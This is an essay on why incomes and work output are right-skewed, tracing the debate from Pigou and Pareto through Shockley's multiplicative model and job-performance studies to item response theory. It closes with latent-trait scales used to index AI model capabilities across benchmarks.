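The British economist A. C. Pigou asked this question in a chapter on "Pareto's law". The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had collected income statistics from several countries, mostly for the nineteenth century, and found that if *N* people earn more than some income, about *N*/*m*^1.5 people earn more than *m* times that income. Doubling the threshold therefore leaves about 35% of them above it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (fourth edition, 1932), Pigou thought this far too loose to be a law. Pareto's own exponents ran from 1.24 for Basle in 1887 to 1.89 for Prussia in 1852, so the share left after doubling the threshold ranged from 42% to 27%.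 Pigou also gave the subject a chapter in his earlier *Wealth and Welfare* and in all three previous editions of *The Economics of Welfare*, according to McLure (2013), *A. C. Pigou's rejection of Pareto's law*.

Even an exact law would not have explained why incomes are skewed. Most incomes lie close together near the bottom of the scale, and a few are far above the average. Heights follow a symmetrical bell curve, and Pigou saw "considerable evidence" that mental characteristics do too. He wrote that "on the face of things" we should expect people's incomes to follow the same pattern as their capacities, but they do not.

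### Pigou's own answers

Pigou suggested that manual and mental workers might be two groups, each with its own bell curve. If we combined the heights of people at a university and at a much larger junior school, there would be too many very tall people for a single normal curve. Likewise, adding a small group of well-paid mental workers to a large group of manual workers would give incomes a long upper tail.

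He thought inherited property was a "more important and more certain" explanation, because a few people own most of it regardless of their ability. He took his figures for the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median from G. P. Watkins's *Growth of Large Fortunes*. The ratio was always somewhat less than two for wages and about two for salaries. It was eight or nine for estates in the Massachusetts probate records and thirteen for French estates.

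These figures explain the very top of the income distribution well, but they leave part of the puzzle standing. In a symmetrical distribution, the person at the 10th percentile is as far below the median as the person at the 90th is above it. If someone at the 90th percentile earns twice the median salary, someone at the 10th would have to earn nothing. Salaries must therefore lean to the right, and nobody inherits a salary. (Pigou did point out that rich parents can buy their children training and entry to lucrative professions, which would make earned incomes more unequal too.)

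The skew persists among people who do the same kind of work, though it should largely disappear there if it came from mixing different groups. In *Luck Run Amok*, Smith (2026) asks Pigou's question about incomes within a single profession. His first attempt at an answer starts from the spacing of people on a normal curve. With an average ability of 100, the middle 10% of people lie between 98 and 102 and are hard to tell apart, while the top 10% run from about 120 to 150. But the bottom 10% are spread out just as widely, so the spacing alone would give incomes two long tails. Explaining the skew also requires a reason why differences at the top are worth more money.

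Workers also choose their occupations, which affects the mixture. In A. D. Roy's 1951 model, each person has a different skill in each of two sectors and takes the job that pays better. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, show that if the logarithms of the skills are normally distributed, free choice makes earnings less unequal than randomly assigning workers to sectors would. Yet the logarithm of earnings across the whole economy is still skewed to the right, even if it is skewed to the left in one of the sectors. Mixing can therefore add to the skew, but skills in this model are lognormal, so they are already skewed before anyone chooses a job.

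### Is the bell curve only an assumption?

Pigou's expectation assumes that capacities are normally distributed on a scale with equal units and that income rises linearly with capacity on that scale. Without the second assumption, normally distributed capacities are compatible with almost any distribution of income.

The premise about capacities had already been questioned when Pigou wrote. In *The logic of the normal law of error in mental measurement*, Boring (1920) warned psychologists that practical success with mental tests did not excuse them from considering first principles. He concluded that testers can validly show how people rank on an ability, but are not justified in assuming that the usual test scales have equal units. He therefore recommended statistics such as medians and quartiles. In 1946, Stevens distinguished ordinal from interval scales, which gave psychologists terms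 for the same problem.

Boring's point removes the contradiction in Pigou's puzzle, because a bell curve that testers build into the scores gives economists no reason to expect a particular distribution of incomes. The economist Harold Lydall made a similar objection in *The Structure of Earnings* (1968). Pareto did not accept that ability was symmetrically distributed. In his later work he claimed that both incomes and marks in ordinary school examinations have a limit below the average but none above it.

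But examination marks have no more natural a unit than IQ points do, so Pareto's skewed distribution of ability is as much a convention as Pigou's symmetrical one. There is still something to explain even if we assume nothing about ability. Output often has a true zero and a unit, so we can compare its spread across activities. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reported that some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or how many words they can speak in a minute. Rescaling IQ cannot remove this difference in spread, because the comparison does not involve IQ.

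### Output as a product of factors

The leading explanation is that output depends on several abilities or habits whose effects multiply. The idea is older than Shockley's paper. Mincer (1958) traced it to an article by C. H. Boissevain in the statistical journal *Metron* on abilities that depend on two or more independent factors. He also cited the psychologist Cyril Burt and Roy's first paper, *The Distribution of Earnings and of Individual Output* (1950).

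Roy tested the idea on measured output instead of income. He looked for groups of workers doing the same task, whose output depended on themselves and not on the speed of a machine or the flow of materials. This choice excludes both inherited property and Pigou's mixture of occupations. For each group he calculated the skewness and a measure of "humpedness", which is the average distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. He then compared both with the values for normal and lognormal distributions.

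Humpedness is 0.80 for any normal distribution and 0.79 for a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2, a plausible spread for routine work, so it is little help in telling the two apart. Skewness is more useful, since it is 0 for the normal distribution and 0.61 for the lognormal. But a sample of 40 values from a normal distribution typically has a skewness about 0.4 away from zero by chance, so data from a small workshop are weak evidence either way. Roy's argument is much easier to test in work where people's output differs enormously, such as research.

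Shockley found that the logarithm of the publication rate was roughly normal in typical research laboratories. To explain this, he broke down the writing of a paper into eight factors:

1. the ability to think of a good problem
2. the ability to work on it
3. the ability to recognize a worthwhile result
4. the ability to decide when to stop and write up
5. the ability to write adequately
6. the ability to profit from criticism
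7. the determination to submit the paper to a journal
8. persistence in making any changes the journal asks for

A researcher who fails completely at any one of these publishes nothing. Shockley therefore took the publication rate to be the product of the eight. A man who is 50% better than another at each would publish about 25 times as fast (1.5^8). To publish fifty times as fast, he would need to be 63% better at each.

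People are rarely much better than others at eight independent things at once, so we should also ask how much they have to vary on each one. Suppose the fifty-fold gap is between researchers two standard deviations above the average in log output and those two below it. The logarithm of output then has a standard deviation of about 1, the value used in the lognormal examples above. If the eight factors are independent and equally variable, the logarithm of each needs a standard deviation of about 0.35, so someone one standard deviation above average on a factor is about 41% better than average. If the factors are correlated at 0.3, high values tend to occur together, and being 22% better on each is enough.

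A product can be skewed even when none of its factors is. The table shows this for independent factors that each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 25% of the mean.

| Number of factors | Standard deviation of the product, as % of its mean | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 79% | 2.2 |

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, quoted in IssaRice's *Multiplicative process*, applied the same reasoning to ability and achievement. If achievement depends on the product of ability, motivation, interest, energy and persistence, it will be skewed even if each factor is normally distributed, and the skew will increase with the number of factors.

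Shockley also offered a model based on a single mental capacity, the number of ideas a scientist can keep in mind at one time. This number may limit his ability to invent, and his rate of invention may rise very quickly with it. For example, if an invention needs four ideas together, someone who can hold four ideas has one combination to try. Someone who can hold five has 5, six gives 15, seven gives 35 and eight gives 70. This capacity is a count, whereas IQ scores are scaled to fit a normal curve, so if the model were right, output would be convex in ability in a quite strong sense. However, the evidence for the model is the same skew it was meant to explain.

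### Other ways to get the same shape

A lognormal distribution of output fits Shockley's account, but it fits others too. Mincer described a model in which ability plays no part and chance events change people's incomes by random percentages each year. The changes add up in logarithms, so log income approaches a normal distribution over time, whatever its starting distribution. If each year's change has a standard deviation of 10%, thirty years of changes produce a standard deviation of about 0.55 in log income among people who were identical to begin with.

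The data also do not fit the lognormal exactly. Zener (1968), working from Shockley's figures, counted papers over four years and noted that more than a third of the staff had published none, whereas a lognormal quantity is never zero. These zeros are only weak evidence against a lognormal distribution of underlying publication rates, because a person's rate can be low without being zero. Someone who publishes one paper every four years on average, at random times, has a 37% chance of publishing nothing in a given four-year period.

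Zener (1970) too treated output as a product of factors, but assumed that each factor is equally likely to take any value from zero up to a maximum. With three such factors, average output is an eighth of the highest possible output, and only about 3% of people reach half of that highest output. The logarithm of output is skewed to the left. So multiplication can produce a long upper tail even when neither the factors nor log output is normally distributed. Zener also found that a Pareto distribution fits the top of the income distribution very well, which he explained separately by how entrepreneurs behave.

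Researchers who count papers or patents often report that output follows a power law, or Pareto-type curve. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* lists such findings in fields from physics to library science, with exponents from about 1 to more than 3. The essay *Leaky Pipelines* objects that researchers do not always compare power laws carefully with lognormal curves, which sometimes fit better. The two curves can look alike over most of the data yet predict very different numbers of extreme performers.

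### What multiplication implies about ability

On the multiplicative account, output is the product of many independent factors, so its logarithm is a sum and tends towards a normal distribution. A test score is also a sum, of many items and subtests, which is a good reason to plot the logarithm of output against ability. Shockley went further and interpreted the logarithm of the publication rate as reflecting "some fairly fundamental mental attribute".

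It is tempting to conclude that multiplication makes output convex in ability, but that does not follow. Suppose that output is ability times motivation times persistence, and that the three are independent. The average output of people with a given ability is that ability multiplied by the average of everything else, which is a constant. Average output is therefore a straight line in ability, even though output as a whole is skewed. (This is the borderline case of the convexity condition in the last section.)

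Output rises convexly with ability if ability improves several factors at once. Suppose that every 15 IQ points add 5% of the average level to each of Shockley's eight factors. Output, the product of the factors, is then 1 at IQ 100, 1.48 at 115, 2.14 at 130 and 3.06 at 145, so the successive gains are 0.48, 0.67 and 0.92. The main question is therefore how many of the factors ability affects, which can't be inferred from the shape of the output distribution alone. Ability plausibly helps a scientist find a problem and recognize a result, but it is less obvious that it makes him determined to submit the paper.

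Even the straight-line relationship between ability and average output depends on the units in which the factors are measured. To say that one person is 50% better than another at recognizing a worthwhile result, we need a scale with a true zero, and nobody has one. Suppose ability alone is 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 at IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145. Average output then rises in equal steps. If ability is instead 1, 1.28, 1.65 and 2.12, so that its logarithm rises in equal steps, average output is convex. Both versions rank everyone in the same order, and IQ is assigned by rank, so each person's IQ would be the same in both. Boring questioned the assumption that ability as a whole is normally distributed, and this explanation makes the same assumption about each component of ability instead.

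The factors multiply if better writing raises output by the same percentage for people who find good problems as for people who find poor ones. We can check this by comparing groups, without putting a number on how well anyone writes or finds problems. Finding this pattern would be stronger evidence for Shockley's account than the shape of the distribution, because a run of luck would not produce the pattern.

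### Pay is not output

Pigou asked about incomes and Shockley about papers, and incomes and papers can have quite different spreads. Shockley compared research workers' salaries with their publications and found that a worker had to increase his output by 30% to 50% to get a 10% raise. If that ratio holds throughout, a fifty-fold difference in output corresponds to a 2.5- to 4-fold difference in pay. Pay would then be strongly concave in output, though it could still be mildly convex in IQ.

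Michael Sattinger showed in 1979 that pay can rise convexly or concavely with skill, even if the workers stay the same. Heckman (2021) sets out the model in *Notes on "Differential Rents and the Distribution of Earnings"*. Each firm employs one worker. Output rises with the worker's skill and the firm's capital, with diminishing returns to each. Firms compete for workers, so the extra pay for a little more skill equals the extra output that skill produces at the worker's firm.

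If output is the square root of the product of skill and capital, it is concave in skill when capital is fixed. But if the most skilled workers go to the firms with the most capital, so that a worker with skill *s* works with capital *s*^*k*, the extra pay for a unit of skill is half of *s*^((*k* − 1)/2). If *k* is 1, this is constant and pay is linear in skill. If *k* is 2, so that capital is more unequal than skill, pay is convex. If *k* is one half, pay is concave. The same workers can therefore have a different pay curve depending on how capital is spread among firms, so the curvature of pay is weak evidence about what able people can do on their own.

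### How much output varies in ordinary jobs

Research laboratories and top salaries are extreme cases. The standard figures for ordinary work come from Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*. John Hunter is the psychologist whose high estimate of the link between tests and job performance Hunt questioned. The three gathered studies of employees' output and expressed its standard deviation as a percentage of average output. They corrected for measurement error, which inflates the variation, and for selective hiring, which reduces it. The standard deviation was about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. It was considerably larger in sales.

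These figures are compatible with a normal curve in the least complex jobs but fit one less well in the most complex jobs, where zero output is only about 2.1 standard deviations below the average. A normal curve there would imply that nearly 2% of employees have negative output. Output in those jobs is probably somewhat skewed to the right, though employers can also create such a skew by dismissing the weakest workers.

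If output is lognormal and its logarithm correlates at 0.5 with IQ, which is at the high end of the estimates, these spreads imply the following.

| Job complexity | Standard deviation of output | Gain in average output per 15 IQ points | Gain from 130 to 145, relative to the gain from 100 to 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 10% | 1.2 times |
| Medium | 32% | 17% | 1.4 times |
| High | 48% | 26% | 1.6 times |

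For research output with Shockley's spread, the corresponding figures are 65% and 2.7 times. Within an ordinary job, output therefore curves upward only slightly with ability. It could curve more across the whole economy, because 15 points raise output more in complex jobs and able people are more likely to hold those jobs.

### Ratings and counts

Whether researchers find even a slight curve in the relationship between ability and performance depends on how they measure performance. Employers care because they often hire the applicants with the highest test scores. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) explains, in a discussion of personality tests, that this practice and the usual estimates of its value are both based on the assumption that performance rises linearly with the score.

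In *Linearity of Ability-Performance Relationships* (1990), Kerry Coward and Paul Sackett tested whether job performance rises linearly with ability. They used 174 studies of the Labor Department's aptitude test, averaging about 210 workers each, and added squared and higher terms to a linear model to look for curvature. Significant departures from linearity were about as common as expected by chance. A single study of that size would detect the curvature in a job of medium complexity only about one time in eight, so the strength of the result comes from the number of studies.

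Most studies of this test measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which tend to be roughly normally distributed. A supervisor with a five-point scale cannot give anyone more than five, and averaging several such ratings brings the distribution closer to normal. Two roughly normal measures with a steady link between them give a straight line, whereas the same workers' skewed output would curve upward against the same scores. Coward and Sackett's finding is good evidence that the link between ability and performance neither weakens nor strengthens much along the scale, but it is not evidence that each IQ point adds the same amount of output.

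In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis compared how well normal and Pareto distributions fitted performance data from 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The Pareto distribution fitted better in about 94% of the samples. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law rather than a normal distribution, and that a small group of stars produces much of the total output.

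James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that O'Boyle and Aguinis's measures had created much of the skew. O'Boyle and Aguinis had counted things like articles in leading journals and nominations for entertainment awards. Such counts record only rare successes, often omit people who had none, and combine people who had very different opportunities. Beck and colleagues argued that performance is much closer to normally distributed when it is measured across the full range of workers in comparable jobs and the full range of what they do.

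Counting rare successes can turn normally distributed skill into skewed output. Suppose that researchers' skill is normally distributed, that each researcher writes ten papers, and that a paper's quality is its author's skill plus normally distributed luck with the same standard deviation. A leading journal accepts only papers whose quality is at least three standard deviations of skill above the average. An average researcher can expect to publish 0.01 papers there, while researchers one, two and three standard deviations above average can expect 0.2, 1.6 and 5. Across these four researchers, average paper quality rises in equal steps, but the expected number of papers in the journal rises by a larger amount at each step.

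The right measure of output depends on the purpose of the work. If a university values only papers in leading journals, the number of those papers is the output it pays for, and that output does rise convexly with ability. If journals set their threshold to ration space, and papers just below it are nearly as useful, the count exaggerates the gap between researchers. Aguinis and O'Boyle argued in 2014 that measuring results suits jobs in which workers already have the skills they need, the link between behaviour and results is obvious, and there are many ways to do the job well. Few of these conditions hold for a new recruit on an assembly line, whose results may depend largely on the machine.

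O'Boyle and Aguinis had compared only two distributions, so any skewed sample was likely to count as a power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), by Aguinis, Harry Joo and Kyle Bradley, compared several distributions on 229 samples, which included bank tellers, call-centre employees and grocery checkers as well as film directors and athletes. A distribution with an exponential tail, which allows for far fewer extreme performers than a power law, fit about 75% of the samples best. The most dramatic claims about star performers therefore look overstated, though exponential output is still skewed enough to curve upward when plotted against a normed score.

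## Do latent-trait models give ability equal units?

Every upward curve so far plots output against a score whose spacing the test publisher took from the normal distribution. Since the 1920s, psychologists have tried to find a better spacing from the test answers. A person's chance of getting a question right depends on their ability and the question's difficulty, so the questions might be used to mark out a scale of ability. If that scale had equal units, the shape of a graph of output against ability would no longer depend on a publisher's convention.

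### Thurstone's ruler

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to put children of different ages on one scale. In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925), he assumed that intelligence is roughly normally distributed within each age group, so if 84% of eight-year-olds can answer a question, it lies one standard deviation below the average eight-year-old. He could place the same question relative to nine-year-olds in the same way, and the questions that both ages had tried linked the two scales.

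Earlier scales followed a method of the psychologist Edward Thorndike that treated ability as equally spread out in every school grade. Thurstone, in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* (1927), tested this on data from M. R. Trabue, who had asked pupils in grades two to twelve to fill in missing words in sentences. For each pair of neighbouring grades, Thurstone plotted the sentences' positions in one grade against their positions in the other. The slope of the line is the ratio of the two grades' spreads in ability. It was 0.92 for the seventh and eighth grades, and over the whole range the spread more than doubled. Thorndike's method had put one sentence at 2.79 units of difficulty using second-graders' data and at 6.83 using twelfth-graders' data. On Thurstone's scale it stayed near 3.8 in almost every grade.

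The straight lines in these plots were a real finding. Ranking can make any single grade's scores normal, but one scale may not make two grades normal at once, and Thurstone said that his method would not apply if a plot came out curved. However, a straight plot doesn't determine the units of ability. If we replace each position *x* by e^*x*, for pupils and sentences alike, ability in each grade becomes lognormal, each sentence still has one difficulty for all grades, and the predicted shares of right answers don't change. Thurstone thought it inevitable to conclude that children become more unlike in this ability as they move up the school, but on a scale that compressed the upper range enough, they would become more alike.

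Thurstone wrote in 1927 that scales of this type have no real zero. A year later he proposed one, in *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*. The spread of ability shrinks towards the younger ages, and it should vanish where there is no ability. He therefore plotted spread against average ability and extended the line to the point where the spread would be zero. The result is sensitive to which grades the line passes through. In his own language-test figures, a line through the second and eighth grades puts the zero about 9.4 second-grade standard deviations below the average second-grader. A line through the sixth and eighth grades puts it only 2.5 below, which would leave about one second-grader in 180 below zero.

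### One model, two shapes

Modern latent-trait models, also called item response theory, drop the assumption that ability is normal in each group. They start from a formula for the chance that a given person gets a given question right. The simplest is the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If θ is the person's ability and *b* the question's difficulty, the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

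A person whose ability θ equals the difficulty *b* succeeds half the time. The gap θ − *b* is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The chance of success is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

The model is attractive because comparisons between people don't depend on which questions they answer. If Ann's ability is one unit above Ben's, her odds of success are 2.7 times his on every question, easy or hard. In a paper for a symposium at Berkeley, Rasch described a class of models in which one can separate facts about persons from facts about test items, and can check the model without knowing either. His example was the number of mistakes children make when reading aloud. A 15-point IQ gap, by contrast, does not stand for any fixed relation between two people's performances.

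This looks like an equal unit. But we can also write ability as ξ = e^θ and difficulty as δ = e^*b*, and the formula becomes

*P* = ξ / (ξ + δ).

Both formulas give the same chance of success for every person on every question, so no amount of answers can distinguish between them. The table is for a question with *b* = 0, which means δ = 1. The last two columns show how many percentage points the chance of success rises from the row above, per unit of each scale.

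| θ | ξ | Chance of success | Gain per unit of θ | Gain per unit of ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 4.7% | | |
| −2 | 0.14 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 84 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 64 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 37 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 13 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 20.09 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 0.6 |

The probability of success is an S-shaped function of θ, convex below the question's difficulty and concave above it. It is concave everywhere as a function of ξ, because its slope, δ/(ξ + δ)², falls as ξ grows.

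The difference matters most for tasks that are far too hard for nearly everyone, the kind that writers on exceptional talent usually have in mind. For these tasks ξ is tiny compared with δ, so *P* is close to ξ/δ. People who are six, five and four units of θ below the difficulty succeed about 0.25%, 0.67% and 1.8% of the time. Their chance of success rises exponentially with θ, by a factor of about 2.7 per unit, but almost linearly with ξ, so each unit of ξ adds nearly the same small amount.

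### Chess ratings

The best-known scale of this kind is the chess rating devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. In its usual modern form, a player who is rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a question and a different unit. Against a player rated 2000, someone rated 1800 can expect to score 24%, someone rated 2200 can expect 76%, and the figures for 2400 and 2800 are 91% and 99%.

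We can convert an Elo rating *R* to a strength of 10^(*R*/400), rescaled so that a 2000-rated player has a strength of 1. Players rated 2400 and 2800 then have strengths of 10 and 100. A player's expected score is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The gap from 2400 to 2800 is the same size as the gap from 2000 to 2400 in Elo points, but ten times as large in strength. Both scales give the same expected score for every game.

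Game results could still refute the model, which implies that odds multiply along a chain of players. If one player scores ten points for every point she concedes to a second, and the second does the same against a third, the first should score a hundred for every point she concedes to the third. Researchers can check this in a database of games without deciding whether ratings or strengths are the true amounts of chess ability.

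Elo originally used the normal curve rather than the logistic one, with a standard deviation of 200 points for each player's performance in a given game. The two formulas agree almost exactly for a 200-point gap, which corresponds to a 76% score, but diverge for larger gaps. A player who scores 99% against an opponent is 798 points stronger by the logistic formula and 658 points stronger by the normal one, which is 4 times the 200-point gap in the first case and 3.3 times in the second. So how much bigger one gap in ability is than another depends partly on which curve the rating's designer chose.

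### Lord's rescaled ability

Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, showed that test data raise the same problem. He used a more flexible logistic formula in which each question has its own slope as well as its own difficulty. On a steep question, a small gain in ability greatly increases the chance of success. Lord (1975), *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, examined six data sets, and in all of them the harder questions tended to be steeper, which he called an "unpleasant situation". He then removed the pattern by relabelling ability.

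Stretching the upper part of the θ scale moves the people there further apart. Each extra unit of ability then brings a smaller gain in their chance of success, so the curves for hard questions become less steep. Nobody's answers or predicted chances change, but any curve of output against ability becomes less convex, because the ablest people are now further to the right.

The logistic form is therefore partly a definition. A tester can always space people so that the curve for any single question is logistic, just as the third tester spaced the four engineers to give a square-root curve. This fixes the spacing, so whether the other questions also have logistic curves is a question of fact. If they do, a single spacing gives all the questions a common form. People need not truly be spaced that way, though, because any other increasing relabelling would give the questions a different common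 form. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) states the general result that the data are equally likely under any strictly increasing transformation of the trait if the items change to match.

### The case for equal units

The most serious argument that θ has equal units anyway comes from the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. Weights and lengths have obvious units because we can put two objects together and compare the pair with a third, but we can't combine two people's abilities this way. Luce and Tukey showed that we can construct a scale with equal units without combining anything if an outcome depends on two things, as success on a test item depends on the person's ability and the item's difficulty, and if the order of the outcomes obeys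 certain rules.

One rule is that a person who is likelier than another to get one question right is likelier to get every other question right too. A less obvious rule, called double cancellation, involves three people and three questions. Suppose Ann is likelier to get question 2 right than Ben is to get question 1. Suppose also that Ben is likelier to get question 3 right than Cal is to get question 2. Then Ann must be likelier to get question 3 right than Cal is to get question 1. If ability and easiness add up, this follows from adding the two inequalities.

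When the rules hold, they give a way to compare differences, which Stevens required of an interval scale. Suppose Ben's advantage over Cal exactly makes up for the switch from an easier question to a harder one, and Ann's advantage over Ben exactly makes up for the same switch. Then the two advantages are equal.

Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), argued that the Rasch model is a practical version of this theory that also allows for chance in people's answers. They analysed two data sets. One came from the US Board of Parole and recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released convicts, such as whether they had finished school. The other, which Rasch had used, held the answers of more than a thousand Danish recruits to an intelligence subtest. For each data set, they grouped people by total score and used a computer program to search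 for the increasing transformation of the success rates that came closest to making them the sum of ability and item easiness. They then compared these abilities with those from the Rasch model.

The two sets of abilities had a correlation of 0.997 in the parole data and 0.990 in the Danish data. The program could fit any increasing curve, and the one it fitted was very close to the logistic. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since they cover only 8 and 13 score groups, and two scales that put groups in the same order usually correlate highly, as IQ does with its own percentiles. The direct tests of the rules were also mixed. In the harder version of the double cancellation test, the parole data broke the rule in 24% of the cases that could test it, and the Danish data in 11%. Some of these violations must be due to chance, because a few score groups had as few as ten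 people in them. Earlier experiments on how loudness adds up across the two ears had violation rates between 0.2% and 2.6%.

Benjamin Wright, one of the three, later argued in *Rasch Model derived from Campbell Concatenation* (1988) that test questions can be joined end to end like rods, and that this is the operation of addition that critics said psychology lacked. Suppose a strong person has θ = 1, a weak person has θ = 0, and a question has difficulty 0. The weak person's odds of getting it right are even, and the strong person's are 2.7 to 1. Now suppose the strong person also gets a second question, of difficulty 2, and we count only the occasions when he gets both right or both wrong. His odds of getting both right are then even, the same as the weak person's odds on the single question.

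But Wright's pairing multiplies the odds on the two questions, and this becomes addition only when we take logarithms to go from ξ to θ. Conjoint measurement leaves the same choice open, because subtracting *b* from θ puts the outcomes in the same order as dividing ξ by δ. The rules establish that Cal stands in the same relation to Ben as Ben does to Ann, but they do not settle whether to call it an equal difference or an equal ratio.

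Defenders can reply that the same objection applies to length. We could label a rod of *x* metres e^*x* and multiply the labels when we lay two rods end to end, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that metres are equal units. I think the reply is fair, but the laws of area, speed and force are simple in metres and awkward on the alternative scale. For ability, the only law we have is the one about test questions, and ξ/(ξ + δ) is at least as simple as the formula in θ.

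Test data also don't always fit a single logistic curve. People guess on multiple-choice questions, so even the weakest test-takers have some chance of success, and able people make careless mistakes. Some curves rise steeply on one side and slowly on the other. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, propose a model that allows for several hidden reasons behind each right or wrong answer. They report that it did best overall on data from PISA 2015, an international test of 15-year-olds. On some items, the chance of success falls as ability rises over part of the range.

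Lopsided curves arise naturally when a task has several steps. Suppose a task has eight steps, each following the Rasch formula with difficulty 0, and a person must get all eight right. People with θ of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then complete the task 0.4%, 8%, 36% and 68% of the time. A tester who recorded only whole tasks, and who spaced people so that the curve for this task was logistic, would put the four people 3.1, 1.9 and 1.3 units apart. A tester who recorded the steps would put each person one unit from the next. So the logistic form gives the same people different spacings depending on what the tester counts as one question.

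### Michell's objection and the test on real scores

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a more basic objection in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000). He argued that psychologists had assumed that attributes such as ability come in amounts instead of testing this empirically. People might differ in ability only by rank, as they might in courage or good taste. Ability would then have no unit, and fitting a model with a numerical θ would merely impose one.

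Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004). They mainly argued that nobody can test the hypothesis of quantity on its own, because it always comes with other assumptions, such as that a single ability lies behind all the answers. Psychologists do test the hypothesis together with these assumptions whenever they check the fit of an item response model, since a model with a numerical trait can fit badly.

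Michell answered that the models get their distances from assumptions about error. If people never made slips or lucky guesses, each would get every question below a certain difficulty right and every question above it wrong. The answers would then show the order of people and questions but not the distances between them. In the Rasch model, all the information about distance comes from how often answers depart from this pattern. Turning those departures into distances requires assuming that chance plays an equally large part at every level of ability. A good fit supports Borsboom and Mellenbergh against the charge that the models make no testable claim, but a model in ξ fits equally well, so fit cannot establish which differences are equal.

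In *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (2014), Benjamin Domingue tried to test whether real scores have equal units. The rules of conjoint measurement apply to true probabilities of success, but researchers see only the proportion of a group that succeeded, which can break the rules by chance even when the true probabilities follow them. Domingue improved a Bayesian method that estimates what the true probabilities could be if the rules held, then checks whether the observed proportions fall within the range this allows. He tried it on simulated answers, then on a reading assessment designed to have equal units, but the results did not clearly support the claim that it did. A pass would have supported the rules of order but left open the choice between equal differences and equal ratios.

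### Scales with a zero

Some psychometricians now propose choosing the scale explicitly. Choi points out that the usual zero of θ is the average of whatever sample the publisher used, so it depends on who was in that sample. The alternative scale runs from 0, where a person can do none of the tasks in a stated domain, to 1, where the person can do all of them. A second version keeps the zero but has no upper limit.

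When all questions have the same slope, taken here as 1, ability on the version without a ceiling is ln(1 + ξ), where ξ is Rasch ability expressed as odds. This is nearly ξ for weak people and nearly θ, the logarithm of ξ, for strong people. A curve of output against this scale can therefore bend differently at the two ends from the curves against ξ or θ.

Choi claims only that the new scales are easier to interpret and faster to compute than the standard models. In three simulations, they showed no gain in measurement. Even their interpretation is uncertain, because in a reanalysis of answers to the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the estimated mastery of people with perfect scores was 67%, 75% or 100%, depending on the estimation method.

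### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers have adopted latent-trait scales because a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models once they score close to 100% on it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. The June 2026 version combined 41 benchmarks into one scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a latent-trait model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score of an AI model on a benchmark is a logistic function of α(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The values are chosen to best match all the scores at once. This is Lord's formula with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Each AI model has a single number for ability, which predicts scores fairly well, explaining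 on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. However, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on coding and worse on a test with images.

The model's predictions stay the same if a constant is added to every *C* and *D*, or if they are all multiplied by a constant and the slopes are divided by it. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a different zero and unit. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, Epoch gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a similar scale to compare the prices of AI services, notes that the zero and unit of its scale are arbitrary and do not affect its price index. This statement applies to changes of zero and unit, but not to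 stretching one part of the scale.

Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and supplies curves that convert it into expected scores. A three-point difference in the index can mean a large difference in scores on one benchmark and very little on another. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano, at its high setting, has an index of 138.8 and solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has 142.0 and solved 19%. Both would score close to the maximum on an easy benchmark. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it ties its scale to no outside quantity, but that this makes the result harder to interpret than a measure such as the length of task that a model can complete.

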